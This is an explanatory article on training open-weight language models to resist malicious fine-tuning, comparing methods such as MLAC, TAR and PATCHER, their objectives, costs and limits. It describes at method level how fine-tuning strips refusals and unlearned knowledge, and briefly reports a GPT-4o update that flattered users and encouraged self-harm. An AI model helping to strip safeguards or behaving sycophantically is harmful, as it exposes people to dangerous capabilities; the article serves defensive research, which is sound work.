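# Training defenses against a distribution of simulated fine-tuning attacks

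## Why safeguards in open models are trained against simulated attackers

Tamper-resistance training is a group of methods for making an AI language model's safeguards hard to remove. In one branch, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model during training, much as a hostile user might after release, and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive. These methods matter most for open-weight models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download and change. No developer can simulate every attack, and it is still an open question whether randomly varying the simulated attacks also protects a model against attacks the developer never simulated.

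### Safeguards inside the weights

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also leave out any filter that came with the model, so lasting protection has to be in the weights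 themselves.

Developers build two main kinds of safeguard into open models. Refusal training shows a model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. Dangerous information, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, stays in the model, but the model learns not to provide it. The other kind of safeguard aims to keep that information out of the model. A developer can leave dangerous texts out of the training data, or can use "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model.

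In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before the model's open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only a small part of the gain. Filtering may be less effective for hacking because attack and defense draw on much the same skills. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better when a developer removes an entire scientific field, and poorly when the aim is to protect a behavior such as refusing.

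### How a few steps of fine-tuning undo them

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of new data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any such update, whether it changes all the model's weights or trains only a small added part. The best-known way of training a small added part is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. LoRA therefore lets people with modest hardware fine-tune models, including people who want to remove the safeguards.

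An attacker can undo the developer's safety training with the same procedure, by training the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, or on texts about the forbidden subject. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that ten harmful request-and-answer pairs can be enough. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Before any attack, 14.7% of their harmful test prompts succeeded. After fine-tuning on a set of 541 harmful exchanges, repeated ten times, an average of 72.5% succeeded.

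Unlearning did little better in the same experiments. One method, RMU, had cut the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 64.9% on average.

Current models show the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had purpose-built defenses. For every model, they found at least one attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left general ability largely intact.

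The most likely explanation is that these safeguards hide knowledge without removing it. A model acquires most of what it knows in the first and by far the longest phase of training, on trillions of words, whereas refusal training and unlearning are brief additions at the end. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, observe that "unlearned" information often remains in the model and is easy to recover. An attacker then only needs to restore access to the model's knowledge of biology, rather than teach it the subject. A comparison in Casper and colleagues also supports this explanation. Fine-tuning undoes ordinary unlearning within dozens of steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), while some models that were never trained on the dangerous texts have withstood thousands.

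Filtering the data, however, requires a decision before the expensive part of training begins, and it does little for refusals, so researchers are also interested in hardening models that already exist. Developers of such defenses often report resistance to thousands of attack steps or more, but Casper and colleagues know of no defense of this kind that resisted more than several hundred when other researchers attacked it. A possible reason they suggest is that each defense was trained against only a narrow class of attacks, and they propose training against a more diverse set. They also allow that such training may have fundamental limits.

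### The order of moves

The order of moves favors the attacker. The defender first publishes one set of weights, θ, and cannot revise them after release. The attacker then studies θ, chooses data, settings and run length to suit it, and fine-tunes a copy. If the attempt fails, the attacker can try something else on a fresh copy. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

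Tamirisa and colleagues limit the attacker's computing budget, for example to 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude anyone who can spend a significant fraction of the cost of training the original model, since such a person could build a model without safeguards. Within the budget, the attacker may change the weights in any way, although the researchers test only fine-tuning.

In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the defender's task takes the form of a constrained minimization. Write A(θ, D) for the weights that result when an attacker fine-tunes θ on a dataset D. The defender looks for

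θ that minimizes ASR(A(θ, D)), subject to usefulness(θ) ≥ u,

where ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model fulfills, and u is the lowest acceptable usefulness of the model as released. The defender does not know D. Simulated attacks stand in for the unknown one, and everything depends on how well they do so.

Qi and colleagues distinguish the average user, who accidentally damages a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose, from the determined adversary, who looks for any attack that works. A defense's average performance over many attacks is a fair measure of how well it handles accidental damage, but a poor measure of how well it withstands an adversary. If a defense stops four out of five attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries five times gets through with probability 1 − 0.8⁵,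 or about 67%.

A defense can be worth having even if it doesn't withstand every attack. Qi and colleagues draw an analogy to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 safe, for example, resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's safeguards should be as specific about the attacker's tools and time.

### From a list of choices to a distribution of paths

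To specify a fine-tuning attack, one has to settle six things:

- the data on which the attacker trains;
- the objective, or loss function L, which scores how far the model still is from what the attacker wants;
- the optimizer, the rule that turns this score into changes of the weights;
- the learning rate η, which sets the size of each change;
- the number of steps n;
- the form of the update, meaning all weights or a small adapter such as LoRA.

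A random seed usually comes on top, fixing the order in which the examples arrive. With the simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent, the attack starts from z₀ = θ and repeats

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇L(zₜ)

until it reaches zₙ. Here ∇L(zₜ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so that each step moves the weights downhill. The sequence z₀, z₁, …, zₙ is the attack path.

If an attacker's data, learning rate and other settings are chosen at random, each draw produces one attack path from the released weights, so a probability distribution over the settings is also a distribution over attack paths. For example, the TAR method of Tamirisa and colleagues drew on six training attackers in its biosecurity experiments. These combined three arrangements of data (either of two collections of biology texts, or harmless text followed by biology) with two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and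 4 × 10⁻⁵. All six used the AdamW optimizer and updated all the weights for 64 steps.

Different attack settings can still produce similar paths. When the steps are small, for example, doubling the learning rate of plain gradient descent makes it follow nearly the same path about twice as fast. Every path also starts at the model's current parameters θ, so the whole distribution of paths shifts each time the defender adjusts the model.

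The defender must also choose how to train against the distribution of simulated attackers. An average-case objective minimizes the expected damage over the training attackers, so a rare attack counts for little even if it is devastating. A worst-case objective minimizes the damage from the most harmful attacker in a stated set. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lies between the two and minimizes the expected damage under the worst probability distribution in a stated set of distributions. Defenders hope that training against randomly varied attackers will carry over to real ones. This approach has a precedent in domain randomization, which trains a robot's controller in simulators whose physics or appearance varies at random.

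### Four meanings of "unseen"

An unseen attacker uses data, settings, a run length or a method that none of the training attackers used. The difference can be as small as a reshuffled dataset or as large as a completely different technique, and a defense may withstand one but not the other. The table sorts the possibilities, with examples compared with TAR's six biosecurity attackers.

| Kind of unseen attacker | What is new | Example |
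|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | Only the random seed, or the sample from the same source of data | The same texts in a different order |
| Inside the range | A setting between simulated values | A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outside the range | A setting, run length or source of data beyond those simulated | 500 steps instead of 64 |
| Different method | The objective, the form of the update, or an attack other than fine-tuning | LoRA; deleting selected weights |

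Optimizers do not lie on a scale, so any optimizer that was absent from the simulations counts as outside the range. An attacker who is new in several respects belongs in the lowest row of the table that applies. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their biosecurity safeguard against 26 attackers. None of these is merely a fresh draw, because all of them ran for 500 steps, which is outside the simulated range. Two also used LoRA, so they count as a different method.

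Changing the order of the fine-tuning examples can be enough to defeat a defense. Qi and colleagues repeated the published attacks on RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text toward random noise. They ran each attack five times with the developers' code, data and settings, changing only the order of the examples. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. RepNoise's developers had switched shuffling off, so they could not have seen this in their own test.

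### Measuring success

Researchers usually measure refusals by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. A person, or more often another language model, judges whether each answer fulfills the request, but a yes-or-no judgment can count vague or useless answers as successes. Hossain and colleagues therefore use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

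To measure hazardous knowledge, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to hazardous information, but not the hazardous information itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A defender wants the model's accuracy to stay near that level after an attack.

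Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could trivially satisfy both measures by overwriting the weights with noise, since the resulting model would resist every attack but be useless. A safeguard therefore counts only if the released model keeps its general ability, which they check with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation.

The attacker also has to preserve the model's general ability. Hossain and colleagues accept an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% from its level before the attack. Without that limit, some attacked models looked dangerous because they had stopped refusing, even though they had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful. A defense can exploit this requirement by making the model lose its general ability when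 attacked. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general ability was low as well, and they regard preserving that ability as the attacker's problem. An honest user can face the same problem if their fine-tuning data includes some of the restricted material.

How much general ability a safeguarded model appears to lose depends on the test a developer picks. Qi and colleagues tested a released version of the TAR biosecurity model before anyone attacked it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that a model can answer without writing a coherent sentence, it scored 55.0%, against 65.7% for the original model, a drop that may seem acceptable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work out in writing, the score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% because many of its answers were nonsense.

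## How the simulated attacks are chosen and used in training

Most methods that train against simulated attacks use two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model. In the outer loop, the defender measures how much damage the attack did to the copy and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack will do less damage. The methods differ mainly in which attacks they simulate and how much computing they use for each one.

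### MLAC, the earliest method

The approach goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Meta-learning usually trains a model's starting weights so that it can later learn new tasks quickly. MLAC instead trains them so that one particular harmful task is hard to learn.

Ideally, an attacker would gain nothing from downloading such a model. Henderson and colleagues measure the attacker's gain as

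max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ)),

where Dₙ is a set of n examples of the harmful task, M is performance on that task, and θʳ is a model with random weights. Both maxima run over the fine-tuning procedures f that the attacker can afford to try. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch. This is a worst-case goal, because it concerns the best procedure the attacker can find. During training, however, the defender has to make do with procedures sampled from a smaller, stand-in set.

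The experiment used BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters, and a collection of short professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognize a person's profession but be useless for recognizing their gender. (The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they", since otherwise even a random model could learn to recognize gender from ten examples.) Each training update went as follows:

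1. Draw a fine-tuning procedure and run it for K steps on gender examples.
2. After every step k, measure the attacker's loss ℓₖ on other gender examples. Also measure the loss ℓ_d of the original model on professions.
3. Change the original weights by θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_d − (1/K)Σℓₖ).

The minus sign before the sum means that the update raises the attacker's loss along the whole path while lowering the loss on professions.

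In practice, MLAC, the earliest method, sampled from similar procedures, such as K steps of the Adam optimizer. The simulated attacker also adapted to the defense. After each round, MLAC adjusted the attacker's trainable learning rate and initial output layer to make the attack more successful.

Raising the attacker's loss can fail as a defense when a task has only two possible answers. A model that always gives the wrong answer has the highest possible loss, but an attacker can make it perfect by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore fitted the best linear correction to the attacked model's outputs before measuring its loss, so that swapped labels no longer counted as a successful defense. This helped modestly, but the number of inner steps mattered far more. With no inner steps and no correction, MLAC reduces to an older technique that removes information from the released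 model without simulating fine-tuning, and that technique did not slow later attacks. With 16 inner steps, attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps did about as badly as if they had started from random weights.

MLAC took 50,000 updates, which is feasible for a model this small. Henderson and colleagues did not settle whether the protection would work for larger models, on data other than those used in training, or against attackers who train adapters.

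### TAR, step by step

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model nearly two thousand times as large. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, they used their own safeguard, Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word). It then trains the model so that its internal state at each token of hazardous text points toward that token's vector. Training on harmless text at the same time preserves the model's normal use of language.

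On its own, this safeguard is fragile. In the biosecurity experiments, accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions rose from 27.3% before any attack to an average of 61.6% afterwards. The safeguard is still a useful starting point. When Tamirisa and colleagues left it out and began with the simulated attacks, the finished model resisted attacks about equally well, but it answered 47.3% of the questions correctly before any attack, compared with 28.1% for the full method.

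The simulated attacks come next. For biosecurity, TAR made 750 outer-loop updates, each with four parts:

1. **Attack.** Draw an attacker from the training attackers and let it fine-tune a copy of the current weights.
2. **Loss after the attack.** Measure a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on the attacked copy. It is low when the safeguard has survived. The attackers train on 80% of the hazardous texts, and the defender computes this loss on the other 20%.
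3. **Loss that preserves ability.** Measure a second loss, L_retain, on the current weights before the attack, using harmless text. It adds the usual error in predicting the next token to the squared distance between the model's internal states and those it had when the simulated attacks began.
4. **Weight update.** Combine the gradients of the two losses, change the original weights accordingly and discard the attacked copy.

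Altogether, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over attacks drawn from the training attackers. TAR therefore has an average-case objective. The two λ's set the balance between resistance and ability. With λ_retain fixed at 1, raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered average accuracy on the hazardous questions after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on general knowledge before any attack also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues chose 4 for their final biosecurity model.

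### The first-order gradient shortcut

To update the original weights, the defender needs to know how a small change in them would affect the loss at the end of the attack. For an attacker who uses plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives the exact answer:

∇_θ L_TR(zₙ) = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηHₙ₋₁) ∇L_TR(zₙ).

Here z₀ = θ is the start of the attack path, zₙ is its end, and I is the identity matrix. The Hessian Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step t. Each factor describes how one attack step stretches or shrinks a small change in the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, each Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Software can multiply by such a matrix without writing it out, but it then has to store or recompute every step of the attack.

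TAR avoids this by replacing every factor with I, which leaves only ∇L_TR(zₙ), the ordinary gradient at the attacked weights. This is equivalent to writing the attacked weights as θ plus a displacement and treating the displacement as a constant. The defender finds the change that would reduce the damage at the end of the path and applies it at the start. Meta-learning researchers call this a first-order method because it needs no second derivatives.

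The approximation can be crude. Suppose that a model has a single weight and that each factor is 0.99. Moving the start of a 64-step attack by one unit then moves its end by 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53 units, whereas the shortcut assumes a full unit. In this case only the size of the update is wrong, but in a model with billions of weights the update can also point the wrong way, because the factors shrink some directions more than others. The shortcut also treats the displacement as a constant, so the gradient does not reflect how a change in θ would divert the attack. If TAR diverts attacks, it does so indirectly, over many rounds.

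### Why entropy worked better than a negated loss

MLAC negated the attacker's loss, so the defender tries to raise the same loss that the attacker tries to lower. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, which is −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a defender who keeps raising it can destabilize the model.

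Tamirisa and colleagues ran into a second problem, even with a cap on the loss. Over 750 updates, the model learned to make the attacker's loss spike in the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the loss soon fell and stayed low for the rest of the run. This is of little use against a real attacker, who cares about the end of the run. TAR averages losses along the path, which may have contributed to the problem, because a very high loss at a few early points can offset low losses later.

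They had more success with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where the sum runs over all tokens in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, and its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Llama 3, which has about 128,000 tokens, that is roughly 11.8. TAR trains the model so that its entropy on hazardous text stays high after an attack. If every token is equally likely, the attacker's cross-entropy is also about 11.8, whatever the right token is. By the end of training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attacks, not just the first few. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value rather than merely raising its starting point.

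The difference resembles the problem of swapped labels in MLAC. A model's confidently wrong output still gives some information about the right answer, but an output that assigns equal probability to every answer gives none. This may partly explain why entropy works better, though the evidence for its advantage is experimental and limited to hazardous knowledge.

Refusal training needs a different loss, because a model that produces random tokens is not refusing. Here L_TR is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two answers over the other. This loss is low if the attacked model still favors a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request. TAR used only 100 outer-loop updates for refusal training.

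### The attackers in TAR's training set

Each of TAR's six simulated biosecurity attackers used one of three data setups and one of two learning rates. One setup used 7,558 passages on cell biology from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Another used 54,258 passages from a biology dataset called Camel. In the third, the attacker trained first on harmless text, then on the passages from the Pile. Tamirisa and colleagues added this setup after a similar attack broke an earlier version of their defense.

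In the mixed runs, TAR chose the switching point as a random fraction of the run, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 3, which has an average of two thirds. In a 64-step run, the switch came at about step 43 on average, and between steps 33 and 52 in roughly two out of three runs. The only other things that varied were the choice of attacker and the order of the examples. All six attackers used 64 examples per step and started at their full learning rate without a warmup.

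For chemical security and cybersecurity, TAR again used six training attackers and the same two learning rates, but one of the three setups used only harmless text. For refusals, it used a single set of harmful answers and three learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵.

The six attackers may also overlap. Doubling the learning rate mostly moves an attacker faster along the same path, so the slower attacker's weights after 64 steps may resemble the faster attacker's after 32. TAR already trains against points partway along each path, so the second learning rate may add little new.

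### Why points on one path are correlated samples

In principle, each outer-loop update should average over many separately drawn attacks. Simulating one attack of every length from 1 to 64 steps, each from scratch, would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 fine-tuning steps per update. TAR instead runs a single 64-step attack and treats its intermediate points as attacks that stopped early. To save more time, it computes the tamper-resistance loss at only some of these points. Computing it at every fourth step, for example, gives 16 losses per update.

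These 16 points are not 16 independent attacks. They come from the same attacker, with the same learning rate and the same order of examples, and every point lies on the way to the next. If the attacker happens to draw an unusual batch early on, it affects all the later points. For m samples that each have variance σ² and correlate with one another by ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m.

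Averaging 16 independent samples would reduce the variance from σ² to σ²/16, but if the samples had a correlation of 0.9, it would fall only to about 0.91σ². The 0.9 is just an illustration, since the actual correlation in TAR is unknown. The intermediate points protect against attacks of different lengths, but they add almost no variety in data, optimizer or learning rate. TAR relies on drawing different attackers from one update to the next for that variety. At one path per update, it simulates 750 paths, or about 125 for each of the six attackers if it draws them equally often.

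### Random draws, weighted groups and learned attackers

TAR's short list can only contain attacks its developers thought of. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a defense for image generators, replaces the list with a probability distribution Φ over fine-tuning settings. It first retrains the generator's decoder, the part that turns the model's internal representation into a picture, so that unsafe content comes out blank. It then protects the decoder and the image-forming network against fine-tuning, one after the other. For each update, Patronus draws one setting from Φ, runs K steps of simulated fine-tuning on unsafe images, and sums the losses measured on other unsafe images after each step. A separate loss preserves the quality of harmless pictures. Patronus recalculates the balance between its two losses at every update, whereas TAR fixes its balance in advance.

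Li and colleagues describe the simulated attacker as a worst-case adversary, but their formula minimizes an average over settings drawn from Φ. Random draws can reach combinations of settings that nobody would have listed, but they may miss a rare, dangerous one. In 750 updates with one draw each, an attacker that makes up a thousandth of the distribution has a 47% chance of never appearing. Even if it appears once or twice, it has little influence on the final weights.

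VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) puts extra weight on whatever currently goes worst. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, a survey and test of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, explain that it pays more attention to the group of safety-training examples on which the model performs worse, an idea related to group DRO. These groups consist of examples that the defender uses to teach safe behavior, so they are not groups of attackers. VAA does not simulate a fine-tuning run either. It adds small disturbances to the weights and trains the model to stay safe despite them. Zloczower and colleagues place it in a family of defenses with the general form

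minimize max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ),

where the maximum runs over all disturbances δ within some limit, L_align measures whether the model is safe and useful, and L_c measures its general ability. A disturbance of this kind has no dataset, optimizer or run length. It can stand for any attack that ends close enough to the released weights, and for no attack that ends farther away.

AntiDote generates attacks with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes in the defended model's internal activations and generates a harmful LoRA adapter from them. Training alternates between the two networks, so that the hypernetwork learns to generate more damaging adapters and the defended model learns to withstand them. Because the hypernetwork adapts to the defense, it can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks or random sampling would miss.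 It can also produce an attack without hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

However, the hypernetwork produces only low-rank adapters, and nothing ensures that they resemble the weights a real attacker would reach by fine-tuning. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) is meant to protect against adversaries who fine-tune all of a model's weights. The hypernetwork cannot simulate this kind of attack, so the defense works only if protection against low-rank changes carries over to unrestricted ones.

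According to Zloczower and colleagues, KT-IPA first removes useful structure from the model's internal activations on harmful inputs, much as RepNoise does. It then trains the model with an objective inspired by prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. This second stage includes adversarial training, so KT-IPA is only partly a method of training against simulated attacks.

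The methods also differ in how closely they approach a worst-case objective. TAR and Patronus average over attacks. AntiDote and, to a lesser extent, MLAC train the attacker to do as much damage as it can, but only within the kind of attack they simulate. VAA emphasizes the worst-performing group, which makes protection more even across examples but not necessarily across attackers.

### PATCHER: longer attacks, used many times

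Real attackers can easily fine-tune for hundreds or thousands of steps, but simulating a run of that length before every update would be very expensive. PATCHER, the method introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, gets around this by using each simulated attack many times. In its standard version, training consists of 15 rounds:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, a simulated attacker trains all the weights for 300 steps on harmful requests paired with helpful answers.
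2. The defender subtracts θ from the attacked weights. The difference, δ, is called the attack vector.
3. The defender returns to θ and makes 1,000 updates, adding the same δ to the current weights each time to imitate an attack.

During these updates, the defender minimizes

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to give safe answers after the attack, and the second trains it to do so before. PATCHER's developers set α to 0.5. Higher values gave more resistance, but with α = 1 the model sometimes became incoherent.

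Like TAR, PATCHER treats the displacement δ caused by the attack as a constant. TAR simulates a new attack after each update, while PATCHER keeps using the same δ as θ changes, so δ gradually becomes outdated. A mathematical analysis in the PATCHER paper suggests that this adds little error as long as the learning rate is small and the defender does not reuse δ for too long.

Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defense updates. Running a new 300-step attack before each update would take 4.5 million attack steps, 1,000 times as many.

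To find out how long an attack vector stays useful, PATCHER's developers replaced it every 200, 500 or 1,000 updates, and then attacked the finished models. The attack success rate was 8.8%, 11.0% and 18.2% respectively on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 16.6%, 18.8% and 26.5% on HEx-PHI, another such set. The standard setting of 1,000 therefore needs the least computation but gives the least robust model. The developers attribute the decline in robustness to the growing error in the gradient, but the number of attacks could also explain it. If the total number of updates was the same each time, the model trained against 75 attacks when the vector was replaced every 200 updates, compared with 15 at the standard setting. The experiment doesn't show whether the model benefited from fresher attack vectors or from a greater variety of them.

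PATCHER's simulated attacks vary little. Every attacker trains on the same harmful dataset, BeaverTails, for the same number of steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and four examples per step. Only the sampled examples and the starting weights change from round to round. The settings could easily be drawn at random, but 15 draws would cover a broad distribution poorly. An attacker that makes up 5% of the distribution would have a 46% chance of never appearing. Making attacks longer leaves less compute for making them more varied, and PATCHER uses nearly all of its compute on length.

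A parallel version shortens the wait for new attacks by running the attacker and the defender at the same time on separate processors. The attacker copies the defender's weights every 1,000 updates and fine-tunes the copy for 500 steps. The defender keeps training in the meantime, so the attack vector is the difference between the attacked copy and the defender's newer weights. This makes the attack slightly out of date from the start, but the two versions performed about equally well on AdvBench.

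### Computing costs

The PATCHER paper compares the method's running time and memory use with those of several other methods. Two of these, Vaccine and Booster, use much simpler stand-ins for an attack. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations while training it to refuse, and Booster simulates a single harmful fine-tuning step. The baseline is ordinary training on safe answers.

| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
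|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 |
| PATCHER, parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 |
| PATCHER, standard | 2.25 | 44.1 |
| TAR (reduced version) | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 |

Booster's simulated attack is only one step, but Booster takes the longest because it needs a new attack for each of 15,000 updates. The standard version of PATCHER takes a little more than twice as long as ordinary training. Running the attacks in parallel cuts the total time by 0.70 hours, or about a third, but doubles the total memory used. That memory is spread over separate processors, so the load on each rises only slightly.

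The figure for TAR is a poor guide to how much computation the original method requires. To give all methods a similar training budget, PATCHER's developers limited TAR to 250 outer-loop updates and gave its attackers four examples per step. With one 64-step attack per update, the simulated attackers processed 64,000 examples in total. By the same calculation, the attackers in TAR's biosecurity training processed about 3.1 million.

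Tamirisa and colleagues do not give a training time, but they used eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory each to train TAR on their 8-billion-parameter model. Even with this hardware, they had to save memory. Both the attacker's and the defender's optimizers store extra numbers for every weight, so they moved the defender's numbers to ordinary computer memory during each attack. They also added up the gradients one at a time rather than holding all the calculations in memory at once. PATCHER's developers repeatedly ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on a model of this size, so they tested the released version instead. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computing resources needed for larger models as a limitation.

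These costs help explain why the training attackers are so few and so similar. The table compares what the methods vary and hold fixed during training.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | The sampled examples; the attacker's learning rate and output layer, which adapt to the defense | The harmful task and the number of attack steps |
| TAR (biosecurity) | Three data setups, two learning rates, the switching point in mixed runs, and lengths up to 64 steps through intermediate points | AdamW, training of all weights, 64 examples per step |
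| Patronus | The fine-tuning setting, drawn at random for each update; the sampled images | The attacker's goal of restoring unsafe images |
| VAA | The disturbance added to the weights; the emphasis on each group of examples | The limit on the size of the disturbance |
| AntiDote | The harmful adapter, generated in response to the model's activations | The low-rank form of the attack |
| PATCHER (standard) | The sampled examples and the weights from which each attack starts | One harmful dataset, AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 300 steps, training of all weights, four examples per step |

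## Mathematical guarantees for attackers outside the training set

Optimization theory and statistics offer several guarantees about cases outside the training set, each of which depends on an assumption about how those cases relate to the training cases. For simulated fine-tuning attacks, the assumption is usually that the real attack had some weight in the training distribution, or that it does about as much damage as some attack in that distribution.

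### Three objectives in one notation

Let a stand for one attacker, with all the settings of the attack fixed. Let ℓ(θ, a) be the defender's loss, here the attack success rate after attacker a has fine-tuned the weights θ, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. The training attackers follow a probability distribution P, and E_P is the average over attackers drawn from P. The defender can choose θ in three ways:

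- average-case: minimize E_P[ℓ(θ, a)];
- worst-case: minimize the largest ℓ(θ, a) over all attackers a in a stated set S;
- DRO: minimize the largest E_Q[ℓ(θ, a)] over all distributions Q in a stated set 𝒬, called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to a 1958 study of how many papers a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. DRO includes the other two objectives as special cases. If 𝒬 contains only P, DRO is average-case training. If 𝒬 contains every distribution on S, the worst one puts all its weight on the most harmful attacker, so DRO becomes worst-case training.

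Suppose a defender has three defenses to choose from, and there are only two possible attacks. The simulated attacker uses attack 1 in 90% of training runs.

| Defense | Loss from attack 1 | Loss from attack 2 | Average in training | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Average-case training picks A. An attacker who studies the published weights then uses attack 2, which always succeeds against A. Worst-case training picks C. Under DRO, the choice depends on 𝒬. If the distributions in 𝒬 use attack 2 at most 30% of the time, A looks better, with a loss of at most 0.3. If they can use it more than 40% of the time, C is better.

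A worst-case guarantee covers only the attacks in its set S. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate of tamper resistance as a lower bound on the number of steps that any attack in a named family needs. The bound therefore cannot exceed the number of steps that the fastest attack in the family needs, and attacks outside the family may need fewer.

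### How much training weight is enough

In the example, attack 2 did occur in training, but too rarely to influence the choice. A short calculation shows how much weight an attack needs. Suppose real attackers follow a distribution Q that makes no attack more than c times as likely as P does. Then

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ q(a) ℓ(θ, a) = Σ p(a) · (q(a)/p(a)) · ℓ(θ, a) ≤ c · E_P[ℓ],

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of attacker a under P and Q. The quotient q(a)/p(a) is called the density ratio, and c is its largest value. This coverage bound holds for any weights θ, however the defender found them, as long as the loss is never negative.

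Suppose one type of attack had 5% of the training weight. An attacker who always uses that type makes it 20 times as likely as it was in training, so c = 20. An average training loss of 0.02 caps the loss from this type at 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. An average of 0.05 gives a cap of 1, which guarantees nothing. The average would be 0.05 if this type always succeeded and all the others always failed, so the bound cannot be improved without knowing how the losses are spread across attack types.

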